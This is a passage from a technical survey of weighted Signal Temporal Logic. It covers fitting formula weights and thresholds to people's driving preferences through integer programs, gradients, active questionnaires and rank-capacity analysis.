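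The theorem is phrased for any objective, and the paper proposes a second one for demonstrations, where a person supplies desirable trajectories instead of comparing pairs. The objective is then the sum of their weighted robustness scores. Order alone is not enough in this case. Suppose the rule is "visit region A or region B". One demonstration reaches only A, with a margin of 2, and another reaches only B, with a margin of 1. If the two weights must add up to one, the two objectives disagree:

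| Weights on A and B | Scores | Sum of scores | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.98 and 0.01 | 1.99 | −3.92 |

Maximizing the sum of scores puts nearly all the weight on A, while maximizing the sum of logarithms gives equal weights. The engineer could keep the original objective by writing each score as the exponential of its logarithm. The theorem would then hold, but the objective would no longer be linear, so the problem would not be an MILP. The condition that the weights add up to one is also nonlinear when written in terms of logarithms.

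Without some such condition, a method that maximizes the sum of scores cannot learn anything from demonstrations that obey the formula. Raising a weight never lowers their scores, so the sum can grow without bound if the weights have no upper limit. If the limit is one, setting every weight to one is optimal, which gives plain STL.

The linear program can't use the squared norm to penalise large weights either, because the transformation turns the sum of terms wᵢ² into a sum of terms exp(2vᵢ), which is not linear. It can penalise the absolute values |vᵢ| instead, but these measure a weight's distance from one rather than from zero. For a weight of 0.1, the squared penalty is 0.01 and the logarithmic penalty is 2.3. For a weight of 1, they are 1 and 0. The logarithmic penalty therefore favours plain STL rather than small weights. Adding the squared norm to the count would also leave the problem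 with no best solution, because shrinking the outermost weights always lowers the penalty and never changes the ranking. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a linear objective and that this may rule out some forms of regularisation.

The Bradley–Terry likelihood is nonlinear with either raw scores or their logarithms, and taking logarithms also changes the probabilities it assigns. With raw scores of 3 and 2, the model gives the first trajectory a 73% chance of being chosen. With the logarithms of those scores, the chance is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%, and rescaling the outermost weights no longer affects this probability.

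### Program size, numerical margins and time limits

The time needed to solve a mixed-integer program can grow exponentially with the number of 0–1 variables. *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015) notes that encoding every min and max typically adds many of these variables, and that the resulting solving time restricts real-time control to small systems. Fitting a formula can use a larger program because it can run overnight, unless a person is waiting for the next question.

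The 2024 crossing template shows how much the encoding matters. Suppose 50 pairs involve 100 different lawful rides of 100 steps each. The stop rule scores plus infinity for every ride, so it can be removed. The table counts the remaining selectors, in addition to one variable for each pair.

| Encoding | Selectors |
|---|---|
| One selector for every operand of every ride | 40,200 |
| Nested mins merged into a single min | 30,000 |
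| The same, but only for the less-liked ride of each pair | 15,000 |
| The same, with each choice written as a binary number | 450 |
| Step weights fixed at one, with one selector per operand of the less-liked ride | 150 |

Merging the nested mins is safe in logarithms as long as each entry keeps its own sum of shared weights. Replacing each sum with a new unknown would make the program fit the split rule again. The saving in the third row is much smaller for rankings, where every trajectory except the top one is the less-liked member of some pair. The binary numbers in the fourth row come from Kurtz and Lin, who use about log₂ n variables to choose among n entries. They found that this encoding helps with long recordings but the standard one tends to be faster for short ones, so the counts are only a rough guide to solving time.

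Fixing the step weights at one reduces the size most, because the engineer can then compute each "always" before the solver starts.

The constants M and ε also need care. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022), which uses the same kind of constraint for planning, calls them "sufficiently large and small numbers", but for fitting, the engineer can calculate them. The 2023 result that weights up to one are sufficient gives v an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, so the engineer has to choose one. If weights may range from 10⁻⁶ to 1, each v lies between −13.8 and 0. With three weights on every path and margins from 0.001 to 100, two entries can differ by at most about 53, so M needs to be only slightly larger than 53 to allow for ε.

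A much larger M slows the solver and can also lead to wrong results. Solvers accept a 0–1 variable if it is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1, often about 10⁻⁵. With M = 53, this lets a constraint be violated by about 0.0005, well below an ε of 0.01. With M = 1,000,000, the violation could reach 10, and the solver could count a pair as correct even though the preferred trajectory scored thousands of times lower than the other. Margins very close to zero cause a related problem because their logarithms are large negative numbers, which require a larger M. After any fit, the engineer should recompute the scores with the exact formula and the fitted weights, then recount the correct pairs.

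The program for the Formula 1 data was too large to finish. Three races with 20 drivers each give up to 570 pairs. With one selector per operand, a race of 53 laps needs about 430 selectors per driver, or roughly 26,000 across all three races before pruning. Karagulle and colleagues gave the solver a warm start from their best random draw, so it could discard any branch whose upper limit was no higher than that draw's count. They stopped it after four hours and reported the best weights it had found, without a proof of optimality. A stopped solver can still report its upper limit, which would show how much improvement might still be possible.

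Results from trajectory planning suggest that longer time limits may not help much with large problems. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) gave the solver SCIP 10,000 seconds per run to find a trajectory that satisfied a formula. SCIP found one in all ten runs for the two smallest of six task sizes, but in only one run for the largest. In planning, the trajectory itself is unknown, so these times do not apply directly to weight fitting. No published study has yet measured how the solving time for weight fitting grows with the number of trajectories, time steps and pairs.

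## Fitting thresholds as well as weights

The published preference studies fit only the weights and keep every threshold constant. In the 2023 driving templates, for example, the speed limit and the position of the crossing are fixed numbers. Karagulle and colleagues also vary only the weights in their 2026 analysis. But people's answers may depend on where a limit lies. A passenger who feels uneasy whenever a pedestrian is within 6 m has a different threshold from a rule of "at least 2 m".

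STL formulas with unknown thresholds are called parametric STL, which predates weighted STL. In the definition from *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017), the unknowns can be thresholds in predicates or time bounds on operators. For example, setting a = 0, b = 2 and k = 3.5 in "at some time between a and b, x exceeds k" produces an ordinary STL formula.

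Researchers have mostly learned these parameters from labelled signals, where each recording is marked as good or bad. For example, *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) uses labelled records of network performance. *ILCL* (2025) learns thresholds from demonstrations in a related logic. Rahmani and Fu learn from comparisons, but of sequences of discrete events, which have no real-valued thresholds. As of late 2026, no paper appears to fit both weights and thresholds to pairwise comparisons, so an engineer who wants to do this has to combine published methods.

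### Why comparisons cannot locate the legal limit

Unlike a change of weight, moving a threshold shifts the margin and can change its sign.

The running example shows the difference. Suppose its first conjunct is a speed limit of 5 m/s and its second is a minimum distance of 2 m. Approach A, with margins (4, 1), then peaks at 1 m/s and passes 3 m from the pedestrian. B peaks at 3 m/s and passes at 4 m, and C peaks at 4 m/s and passes at 7 m. Suppose a passenger ranks them A, B, C.

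| Change to plain STL | A | B | C | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
| Speed limit tightened by 1.5, to 3.5 m/s | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | C becomes a violation |
| Distance limit loosened by 1.5, to 0.5 m | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | A pass at 0.6 m becomes lawful |

All three changes produce the passenger's order. Any loosening of the distance limit by more than 1 m would do so too.

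The last two rows have identical gaps because each score in the last row is 1.5 higher than the one above it. All three fitting objectives depend only on gaps, so no number of comparisons can distinguish a stricter speed limit from a laxer distance limit. More generally, if each clause has a single weight, loosening every threshold by c divided by its clause's weight raises every score by c and preserves the order. Comparisons can show how the limits lie relative to one another, but not which score should be zero.

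Labels do contain that information, so threshold learning suits classification. *Guided by Stars* (2025) states the unweighted version of this result: once every "not" is absorbed into its predicate, shifting all thresholds by δ shifts the robustness by δ. Its method uses such shifts to place the zero between one class of trajectories and the others.

The soundness proof still holds after a threshold changes, but it applies to the new formula. A positive score for the pass at 0.6 m correctly indicates that the car kept at least 0.5 m away, but it no longer indicates whether the car kept the legal 2 m away.

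### Rankings that need both

Fitting thresholds as well as weights doesn't fix every case where weights alone fail. In the running example, no combination of weights and thresholds ranks B last. If B's score comes from its speed margin, C scores lower because its speed margin is smaller. If B's score comes from its distance margin, A scores lower because its distance margin is smaller.

But fitting both can help in other cases. The table shows four rides under an acceleration limit of 10 m/s² and the 2 m distance rule. A passenger prefers E to F and G to H.

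| Ride | Peak acceleration | Closest distance | Original margins | Score with a 5.6 m limit and weights of 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 m/s² | 7 m | (9, 5) | min(9, 8.4) = 8.4 |
| F | 2 m/s² | 12 m | (8, 10) | min(8, 38.4) = 8 |
| G | 7 m/s² | 12 m | (3, 10) | min(3, 38.4) = 3 |
| H | 1 m/s² | 6 m | (9, 4) | min(9, 2.4) = 2.4 |

This passenger would rather brake hard than pass at 6 m, but is content to pass at 7 m. Weights alone can't express this. With k as the ratio of the distance weight to the acceleration weight, G beats H only if k is below 0.75, and F then scores twice as much as E. Thresholds alone also fail, because any shift that puts G above H leaves F above E. Fitting both works. Tightening the distance limit by 3.6 m reduces the margins of E and H from 5 and 4 to 1.4 and 0.4, which makes their ratio much larger. The weight then scales these margins up so that they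 are comparable to the acceleration margins.

### Gradients for thresholds

Leung and colleagues represent a predicate's threshold as a node in the computation graph, so automatic differentiation computes its gradient along with the others. Newer tools with automatic differentiation could do this for long recordings. *ScanSTL* (2026), for example, needs memory proportional to the recording's length, whereas the masks in *STLCG++* can need memory that grows with the cube of that length for "until".

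Combining these threshold nodes with the 2023 preference loss would be straightforward, though nobody has published it. On the critical path, the score is the base weight times the margin. Its derivative with respect to the threshold is therefore minus the base weight, while its derivative with respect to a weight is the score divided by that weight. When the margin is close to zero, the gradient for the weights approaches zero, but the gradient for the threshold remains useful.

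Gradient descent adjusts a legal limit like any other parameter. Suppose the passenger's only answer is "A over B", and the fit starts from plain STL with the weights held at one. The gradient tightens the speed limit and loosens the distance limit at the same rate. A scores higher than B once each limit has moved by just over 0.5, and by then the formula allows the car to pass a pedestrian at slightly less than 1.5 m. If the engineer forbids any loosening, the speed limit has to fall below 4 m/s for A to score higher, which makes C a violation.

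Fitting the thresholds also doesn't get gradient descent unstuck when the distance margin determines the scores of both A and B. Moving the distance threshold changes both scores equally, and moving the speed threshold changes neither, so the gap between the scores has zero gradient with respect to both thresholds.

### Weighted-STL neural networks

Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, train weights and thresholds together on labelled data. Their network has one neuron for each subformula. The engineer chooses the operators and time intervals, and backpropagation adjusts the weights and, in each predicate a·s ≤ c, both the threshold c and the coefficients a. Training therefore also determines which measured quantities the predicate uses. The loss is exp(−ζ·l·r), where l is the label (1 or −1), r is the score and ζ is a positive constant, so it is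 small when the score has the same sign as the label.

They tested the network on sensor data from an office, using 16-minute segments to tell whether the room was occupied. The formula was a single "always" over 16 steps. It classified 99.46% of 186 test segments correctly, while four standard methods, including logistic regression, reached 100%. Training took 0.385 seconds, compared with 269.7 seconds for an earlier method that learned an unweighted formula. The learned predicate depends almost entirely on one sensor and amounts to "light intensity of at least about 131". Training could find this threshold because the labelled segments included both occupied and empty rooms.

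Their scoring rule isn't suitable for a safety guarantee. It replaces the exact minimum with an average in which each entry r counts in proportion to its weight times exp(−r/σ). Suppose a car is 1 m too close at one step and has 2 m to spare at the next. With σ = 1, the value used in the office test, equal weights give a score of −0.86. If the second step has 20 times the weight of the first, the score rises to +0.50, even though the car still broke the rule.

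This is less of a problem for classification, where ignoring an unrepresentative minute can be harmless. Yan and Julius set the smallest weights to zero to save memory, and accuracy stayed at 99.46% with 8 of the 16 weights. In a distance rule, a zero weight would make the rule ignore the distance at that step. An engineer who adapts the network to preferences should therefore replace the label loss with a loss on score gaps and restore the multiplicative min and max.

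*Weighted Graph-Based Signal Temporal Logic Inference Using Neural Networks* (Baharisangari, Hirota and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to data spread over a graph. One network learns the operators and a second learns the parameters, again for classification.

### Grid search and integer programming

A simpler procedure, also unpublished for this problem, puts the weight fit inside a search over thresholds.

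1. Choose a few candidate values for each threshold that may move.
2. For each combination, recompute the margins and fit the weights by any of the existing methods.
3. Keep the combination that orders the most pairs correctly, and prefer the original thresholds when there is a tie.

For rides E to H, any distance limit between 5.4 and 7 m can produce the passenger's order, so a grid search with 0.5 m steps finds a solution at 5.5 m. At limits of 6 m or more, H no longer has a positive score.

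Each added threshold multiplies the number of weight fits, so two thresholds with ten values each require 100 fits. At 1,000 random draws per fit, the search takes 100,000 valuations, which is manageable. If each fit used the full four hours that Karagulle and colleagues gave their solver for the Formula 1 data, the search would take more than two weeks. When 100 combinations are tested on a few dozen answers, one is also likely to fit well by chance, so the engineer should hold back some answers to check the best combination.

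The logarithmic integer program can't include the thresholds as extra unknowns, because log(h − θ) is not linear in an unknown threshold θ. Pruning fails as well, because it depends on signs that can change with the thresholds. In the earlier example, where a signal must lie between 0 and 5 at some step, pruning removed a step with the value −1. If the lower limit moved to −2, that step would satisfy the rule and its weight would matter again. If the upper limit moved to 3, pruning would have to remove a step with the value 4.

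An exact joint fit is still possible if the engineer fixes all time-step weights at one and gives each predicate a single weight w. The weighted margin w(h − θ) then equals wh − u, where u = wθ. Since h is known, this is linear in w and u, so the solver can handle it with the usual selectors, without logarithms or pruning. The threshold is then θ = u/w. If the engineer measures θ from the legal limit, in the direction that makes the rule stricter, the constraint u ≥ 0 permits only tightening. For rides E to H, this program could return weights of 1/6 and 1 with u = 3.6 for distance, which is the solution in the table divided by six. This approach has not been tested on real preference data, and it cannot learn preferences about timing.

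### Learned margins in a driving controller

*Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cho and Oh, 2018) describes a car controller that learns when to break rules. The controller requires each rule's robustness to exceed a learned margin r, which has the same effect as shifting all the rule's thresholds by r. A positive r makes the rule stricter, and a negative r permits a violation. Cho and Oh use Gaussian process regression on expert demonstrations to estimate r for each rule, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. The margin varies with the current situation, such as the positions of other cars.

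In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The learned margin for "do not cross the centre line" is positive while another car is approaching and negative when the road is clear, so the car waits and then drives around the obstacle. In a second simulation, based on US Highway 101, the car at one point breaks both the speed limit and a rule about slowing down behind other cars. Cho and Oh think this is probably because a car is approaching fast from behind.

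Demonstrations can justify such exceptions because they show experts breaking a rule in a particular situation, which comparisons between lawful rides never show. Even so, Cho and Oh restrict what the car can learn. Their method lets the user set a range for each margin, and they set the minimum to zero for the rule against hitting the obstacle. When the situation is too unlike the demonstrations, the margin r returns to zero, which restores the rule as written.

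### Protecting the legal rule

Keeping the legal thresholds fixed and fitting only the comfort thresholds isn't enough to preserve the ranking guarantee. In the 2024 crossing template, the 2 m limit would stay and the limits on acceleration and jerk could move. If the fit lowers the acceleration limit from 10 to 4 m/s², then with equal weights a lawful ride that peaks at 6 m/s² scores −2. A gentle ride that breaks the 2 m limit by passing the pedestrian at 1.9 m scores −0.1 and ranks higher.

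Allowing thresholds only to tighten has the same weakness. A ride with a positive score is still lawful, since a car that keeps 5.6 m away also keeps 2 m away. But a lawful pass at 3 m now has a negative score and can rank below an unlawful ride.

Making a rule's condition stricter can weaken the rule. The 2023 crossing rule applies only if the car is short of the crossing, so requiring the car to be at least 5 m short would switch the rule off for the last 5 m. The engineer should therefore move every "not" inwards before deciding which way each threshold may go. Lengthening a time interval makes "always" stricter and "eventually" laxer.

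A more dependable safeguard is to use two formulas. The first contains the legal rule with its original thresholds and determines whether a ride is lawful. The second contains the fitted weights and thresholds, and its score ranks only the lawful rides, even if some of their scores are negative. Every unlawful ride ranks below every lawful one regardless of the fit, so the second formula's thresholds can safely move in either direction. However, the sign of the fitted score no longer shows whether a ride is lawful, so any system that uses the score must also check the first formula.

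## Choosing which comparison to ask next

The fitting methods so far start from a finished list of answers, some of which add nothing. In the running example, weights that rank A above B also rank A above C and B above C, so a person who answers "A over B" has settled the other two questions if they answer without error. In 2024, Karagulle and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a questionnaire that uses each answer to choose the next question.

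### The procedure

1. Draw M weight valuations at random from the positive part of the unit ball, and compute the score of every trajectory under each of them.
2. Scale up the outermost weights until the smallest score gap reaches a chosen level.
3. Give each valuation the same starting probability, P(w) = 1/M.
4. For every pair q that the person has not yet seen, compute the expected information gain G(q), and ask about the pair with the largest gain.
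5. After the answer a, update every valuation by Bayes' rule: the new P(w) is P(a | q, w) · P(w), divided by the sum of the same product over all M valuations. The Bradley–Terry model supplies P(a | q, w).
6. Stop when one valuation reaches a probability of 99%, when the questions reach a set limit, or when no pairs remain. Return the most probable valuation.

The scores stay the same throughout the session, so a long recording or a deeply nested formula slows down only the preparation. The published pseudocode should use "and" to join the three conditions for continuing the session. It uses "or", which would prolong the session until all three fail.

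To compute the gain, let p(w) be the probability that a person with weights w picks the first ride of the pair, and let p̄ be the average of p(w) under the current probabilities. The function h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a two-way choice in bits. The expected gain is then

G(q) = h(p̄) − Σ P(w) · h(p(w)), summed over the sampled valuations.

Bıyık and colleagues, who proposed this rule for learning robot reward functions, interpret the first term as the learner's uncertainty about the answer and the second as the person's uncertainty. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy to choose. For two identical rides, both terms equal one bit, so the gain is zero. Bıyık and colleagues prove that an older rule, volume removal, gives such a pair its highest possible score. They also suggest assigning each question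 a penalty and stopping when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. Karagulle and colleagues instead use the confidence level and the question limit to decide when to stop.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the sample contains only two valuations, (1/3, 1) and (1, 1/3). Under the first, trajectories A, B and C score 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Under the second, they score 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The gap between A and C is therefore +2/3 or −2/3, and the two valuations give the answer "A over C" probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34. If the person gives that answer, the first valuation's probability becomes

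(0.66 × 0.5) / (0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.5) = 0.66.

Tripling all the weights leaves both rankings unchanged but widens the gaps to +2 and −2. The same answer then has probability 0.88 under the first valuation and 0.12 under the second, and observing it raises the first valuation's probability to 0.88. The size of the weights therefore determines how decisive people are in the model and how much one answer changes the valuations' probabilities.

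| Question | Expected gain, original weights | Expected gain, tripled weights |
|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0.076 bits | 0.473 bits |
| A or B | 0.020 bits | 0.160 bits |
| B or C | 0.020 bits | 0.160 bits |

"A or C" is the best first question at either scale because both valuations have their widest gap on that pair. The scale does affect when the session ends. If the person answers all three questions in line with the order A, B, C, the first valuation reaches 79% with the original weights and 98% with the tripled ones, so neither session reaches 99%. With weights ten times the original size, the first answer alone would push a valuation above 99% and end the session.

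Without step 2, most questionnaires would yield almost no information. The 2024 crossing template has 307 weights, and in a Euclidean unit ball of that dimension a typical weight is about 0.06. A lawful ride's score is a margin multiplied by three such weights, so the scores differ by about a thousandth and every answer has a probability close to one half.

Karagulle and colleagues point out that differences in scale between valuations also cause a bias. The valuations (1/3, 1) and (1, 3) rank everything identically, yet after the answer "A over C" the larger one is ahead by 0.57 to 0.43. Scaling each valuation by its own factor would remove this bias, but raising the smallest gap with one common factor would not.

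Raising the smallest gap between scores to a set level can make the typical gap very large. If 17 scores fall at random along an interval, the average gap between any two of them is roughly a hundred times the smallest gap. Raising the smallest gap to 0.58, the level in the study with people, would bring the average to about 55. At that gap, the model gives a contrary answer almost no probability, so one accidental wrong answer could eliminate the right valuation.

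### The agreement bound

The most probable valuation, w*, is not always the one that matches the most answers. Karagulle and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can differ. Their premise is that no sampled valuation gives any answer a probability strictly between u and 1 − u, where u is at most one half. Step 2 ensures this, because a smallest gap of Δ corresponds to u = 1/(1 + exp(Δ)). If w̄ is the sampled valuation that matches the most answers, then w* and w̄ agree on at least

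1 − log(1 − u)/log(u)

of the questions asked.

The proof compares the worst case for w̄ with the best case for a rival. Suppose that after L questions, w̄ matches every answer but gives each one only the minimum probability, 1 − u, so its likelihood is (1 − u)^L. The rival misses N answers, each with the highest probability the premise allows for a miss, u, and matches the rest with near certainty, so its likelihood is about u^N. The rival's likelihood can equal or exceed that of w̄ only if u^N is at least (1 − u)^L, which means N is at most L · log(1 − u)/log(u).

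| u | Smallest gap | Guaranteed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 95% |
| 0.32 | 0.75 | 66% |
| 0.36 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 44% |
| 0.46 | 0.16 | 21% |

The study with people used u = 0.36 and up to 12 questions, so the bound allows w* to miss five answers that w̄ matches. A guarantee of 56% is very weak, since two valuations that answered at random would agree half the time on average. The bound also covers only the questions already asked, and the engineer can count how many of those answers w* matches. It is more useful for describing the trade-off in choosing u. A small u keeps w* close to the best match on the questions asked, but w* then predicted other answers badly in the tests below.

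The proof also assumes that w̄ matches every answer, which the theorem does not state as a condition. Otherwise, the bound can fail. For example, with u = 0.36, w̄ might match 11 of 12 answers but give the twelfth a probability of one in a million. Another valuation might match the twelfth answer and one other with near certainty, but miss the remaining ten, giving each a probability of 0.36. Its likelihood would be about 1 in 27,000, compared with at most one in a million for w̄, even though the two valuations agree on only one of the 12 questions. The guarantee therefore does not cover people whose answers no sampled valuation fully reproduces, who will include many inconsistent people.

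### Looking one question ahead

An ideal questionnaire would plan a follow-up for every possible answer. Finding the best such plan is computationally hard, so the procedure is greedy and considers only the next question. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) states the known guarantee that, if people never make errors, the greedy rule needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the smallest starting probability of any hypothesis. For 1,000 equally probable valuations, this factor is 7.9.

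That guarantee depends on adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a question never grows as answers come in. When answers are error-free, each one permanently rules out some valuations. The benefit of a question is then the share of the starting probability it is expected to rule out, which can only shrink. Noisy answers never rule out a valuation for good, and a question's information gain can grow as answers come in.

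With the tripled weights, the first valuation has probability 0.88 after the answer "A over C", and asking "B or C" has an expected gain of 0.07 bits. If the person next answers "B over A", which is unlikely under the first valuation, that valuation's probability drops to 0.73. The expected gain from "B or C" then rises to 0.13 bits, because it is now less certain which valuation is right.

Bıyık and colleagues claimed a guarantee for the greedy rule even with noisy answers, arguing that information gain has diminishing returns. Returns do diminish on average over the possible answers if people's errors are independent, so the guarantee suits a questionnaire fixed in advance. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the adaptive guarantee no longer applies. Golovin and colleagues construct noisy problems with n hypotheses in which the greedy information rule needs on the order of n/log n times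 as many tests as the best strategy. In these problems, several tests reveal far more together than they do separately, so a rule that looks only one step ahead undervalues them.

*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves a weaker guarantee that tolerates noise, provided the hypotheses imply sufficiently different answers. Karagulle and colleagues note that they could use it only if their procedure could repeat questions. Even then, the guarantee would probably be weak, since two neighbouring valuations in a random sample can imply almost identical answers to every question.

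Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between lotteries, with the same logistic noise as in the Bradley–Terry model, and tried to identify which of four economic theories had generated the choices. Greedily picking the question with the highest expected information gain clearly beat picking questions at random. The rule that is near-optimal when answers contain no errors did worse than random selection.

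### Tests with simulated people

Karagulle and colleagues tested the questionnaire on their 2024 crossing and overtaking scenes. Each scene has 17 trajectories, which make 136 possible pairs. In each run, they used a randomly chosen valuation to simulate the person's answers.

The first test compared selected questions with random ones. The simulated person's valuation was in the sample, and the answers contained no errors. Each session continued until it reached 99% confidence, with no limit on the number of questions. The table summarises 100 runs.

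| | Crossing, information gain | Crossing, random | Overtaking, information gain | Overtaking, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right valuation | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Median questions | 10 | 25.5 | 10 | 24 |
| Mean questions | 18.1 | 37.0 | 10.4 | 26.1 |
| Standard deviation | 29.8 | 33.6 | 0.7 | 12.7 |

Choosing questions by information gain cut the median number of questions by more than half. The crossing scene also had a few very long sessions. Its mean and standard deviation are about what would result if six runs had gone through all 136 pairs and the others had stopped after about ten. A run would go through every pair if two sampled valuations were too alike to separate.

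The paper does not give the number of valuations in the sample, but the overtaking figures put a rough upper limit on it. Identifying one of M equally probable valuations with yes-or-no questions takes at least log₂ M questions on average, so a mean of 10.4 questions means M was at most about 1,350. The questionnaire was therefore efficient, but the sample was small. If the valuations that reproduce a person's order fill one ten-thousandth of the sampling region, a sample of 1,350 has a 13% chance of containing one.

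With a limit of 20 questions and error-free answers, the most probable valuation matched nearly all the answers given, whatever the value of u, but at low values it did poorly on the full set of 136 pairs. Karagulle and colleagues explain that when answers are modeled as almost certain, all valuations that match them end up about equally probable, so the choice among them is arbitrary. That doesn't fully explain the result, because another question to which those valuations give different answers should have a high expected gain. For u between 0.32 and 0.46, the procedure found the right valuation in fewer than 12 questions. Above that range it needed more, because each answer shifts the probabilities only slightly. Karagulle and colleagues used values from the 0.32–0.46 range in all their experiments, so their setting is based on simulations in which the right valuation was available and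 the person made no mistakes.

The third test simulated noisy answers, with u = 0.4 and a limit of 12 questions. For each question, the simulation drew a random number between 0.6 and 1. If the model's probability for the person's usual answer exceeded that number, the person gave that answer. Otherwise, the person answered at random. The procedure still found the right valuation in 96% of crossing runs and 97% of overtaking runs. When it failed, the valuation it returned agreed with the right one on at least 89% of all crossing pairs and 79% of all overtaking pairs.

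This noise rarely causes wrong answers when the gap between the scores is wide. If the random number is uniform and the random answers are split evenly between the two options, the usual answer comes out wrong half the time when its probability is 0.6, but only about 1% of the time when its probability is 0.99. The test therefore covers hesitation between similar scores but hardly covers lapses of attention, which can spoil an easy question as readily as a hard one.

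The fourth test used a valuation outside the sample. This makes it the most realistic test in this respect, since a real person's weights will almost never be among the sampled ones. It used u = 0.4 and allowed up to 20 questions.

| | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean questions | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| Agreement on the questions asked | 95% | 98% |
| Agreement on all pairs | 88% | 83% |

On average, the returned valuation ordered about 16 of the 136 crossing pairs and 23 of the overtaking pairs wrongly. Yet the average session ended well short of the limit, so many sessions had reached 99% confidence. This confidence is only relative to the other valuations in the sample. One valuation can quickly reach 99% in a sparse sample because the others are even worse. If the sample is dense, several good valuations split the probability, and the session may never reach the threshold even though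 any of them would do. An engineer can use the integer program that Karagulle and colleagues published in 2025 to check whether weights outside the sample match more of the answers. With only 12 pairs, that program should be far smaller than the one for the Formula 1 data.

In all four tests, the simulated person's preferences came from a valuation of the template, so no test included someone like the person in the running example who ranks B last, whose order no weights can reproduce. The probabilities would still add up to one for that person, so the procedure could end with high confidence in a valuation that gets some of their preferences wrong.

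## Checking which rankings a formula can produce

Sometimes the best weights a search finds still contradict several of a person's answers. The person may be inconsistent, the search may have missed better weights, or the template may be unable to produce the person's ranking. An engineer should find out which of these is the cause before rewriting anything.

A person's answers are inconsistent if they change when a question is repeated or if they form a cycle. In the 2023 stop-sign scene, Karagulle and colleagues found that every method, including two baselines that don't use weighted STL, predicted held-out answers less well for the less consistent participants. If a weighted STL formula and a general-purpose classifier both fail on the same person's answers, inconsistency is the first cause to suspect.

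If the integer program can run to completion, a weak search is easy to detect. If the program proves that no weights match all the answers, more sampling won't help. The engineer then removes any cycles, pairs in which the person preferred a violation, and ties at zero, since no weights can fit these. If the program still can't match the remaining answers, the template cannot produce that person's order.

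That result covers only one person's answers, but an engineer who writes a template for many passengers would want to know in advance which rankings it can produce.

### Achievable rankings, rank-realizability and rank-capacity

Karagulle and colleagues (2026) study which rankings a formula template can produce. For a template and a set of d trajectories, a ranking is achievable if some positive weights give the trajectories strictly decreasing scores in that order. The template is rank-realizable over the set if it can achieve all d! possible rankings, which is 24 for four trajectories. Its rank-capacity is the size of the largest set over which it is rank-realizable. A capacity of 5 means that the template can achieve all 120 rankings for at least one set of five trajectories, but not necessarily for every such set.

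Rank-capacity resembles the VC dimension in learning theory, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. But Karagulle and colleagues see no simple way to carry results over from one to the other. For linear scores, Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted exactly how many rankings are possible. If the points are in general position, the count depends only on the number of points and dimensions. Four such points in a plane have 12 possible rankings. With weighted STL, the count also depends on the particular trajectories and on how the engineer wrote the formula.

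### Four trajectories and two equivalent formulas

The 2026 paper illustrates this with the formula φ = "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" at a single time step and four trajectories with margins (x, y) of s₁ = (8, 1/8), s₂ = (2, 1/2), s₃ = (1/2, 2) and s₄ = (1/8, 8). Each trajectory's score is min(w₁x, w₂y), so the ranking depends only on the ratio k = w₂/w₁.

| k | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| above 16 | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄ |
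| 4 to 16 | s₂, s₁, s₃, s₄ |
| 1 to 4 | s₂, s₃, s₁, s₄ |
| 1/4 to 1 | s₃, s₂, s₄, s₁ |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | s₃, s₄, s₂, s₁ |
| below 1/16 | s₄, s₃, s₂, s₁ |

The formula therefore achieves six of the 24 rankings. Karagulle and colleagues list seven, but two of these (s₃, s₂, s₁, s₄ and s₂, s₃, s₄, s₁) would require k to be both above and below 1, and their list omits the fourth ranking in the table. Any four trajectories can give at most seven rankings with this formula, because they form six pairs and each pair changes order at most once as k rises. This example gives six because two pairs change order at the same value, k = 1.

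By the same argument, the formula can produce at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings of n trajectories. For three trajectories, that is at most four of the six possible rankings, as in the running example, so the formula's rank-capacity is 2.

Now suppose the engineer writes "φ or φ". A trajectory satisfies this formula exactly when it satisfies φ, but each copy has its own weights. The score becomes

max(min(a·x, b·y), min(c·x, d·y)).

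To get any desired order, one can choose a target score between 1/4 and 1 for each trajectory, then set a to 8 times the target for s₄, b to half the target for s₃, c to half the target for s₂, and d to 8 times the target for s₁. The paper allows targets down to 1/8, which is too low for some orders. For example, the order s₁, s₄, s₂, s₃ is impossible under φ. Targets of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in that order give a = 6.4, b = 0.2, c = 0.3 and d = 7.2.

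| Trajectory | First copy | Second copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s₂ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| s₃ | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| s₄ | 0.8 | 0.0375 | 0.8 |

The first copy determines the scores of s₃ and s₄, and the second determines those of s₁ and s₂. Each trajectory's score depends on its own weight, so all 24 rankings are achievable. The same change lets the formula fit the preferences of the person in the running example who ranks B last.

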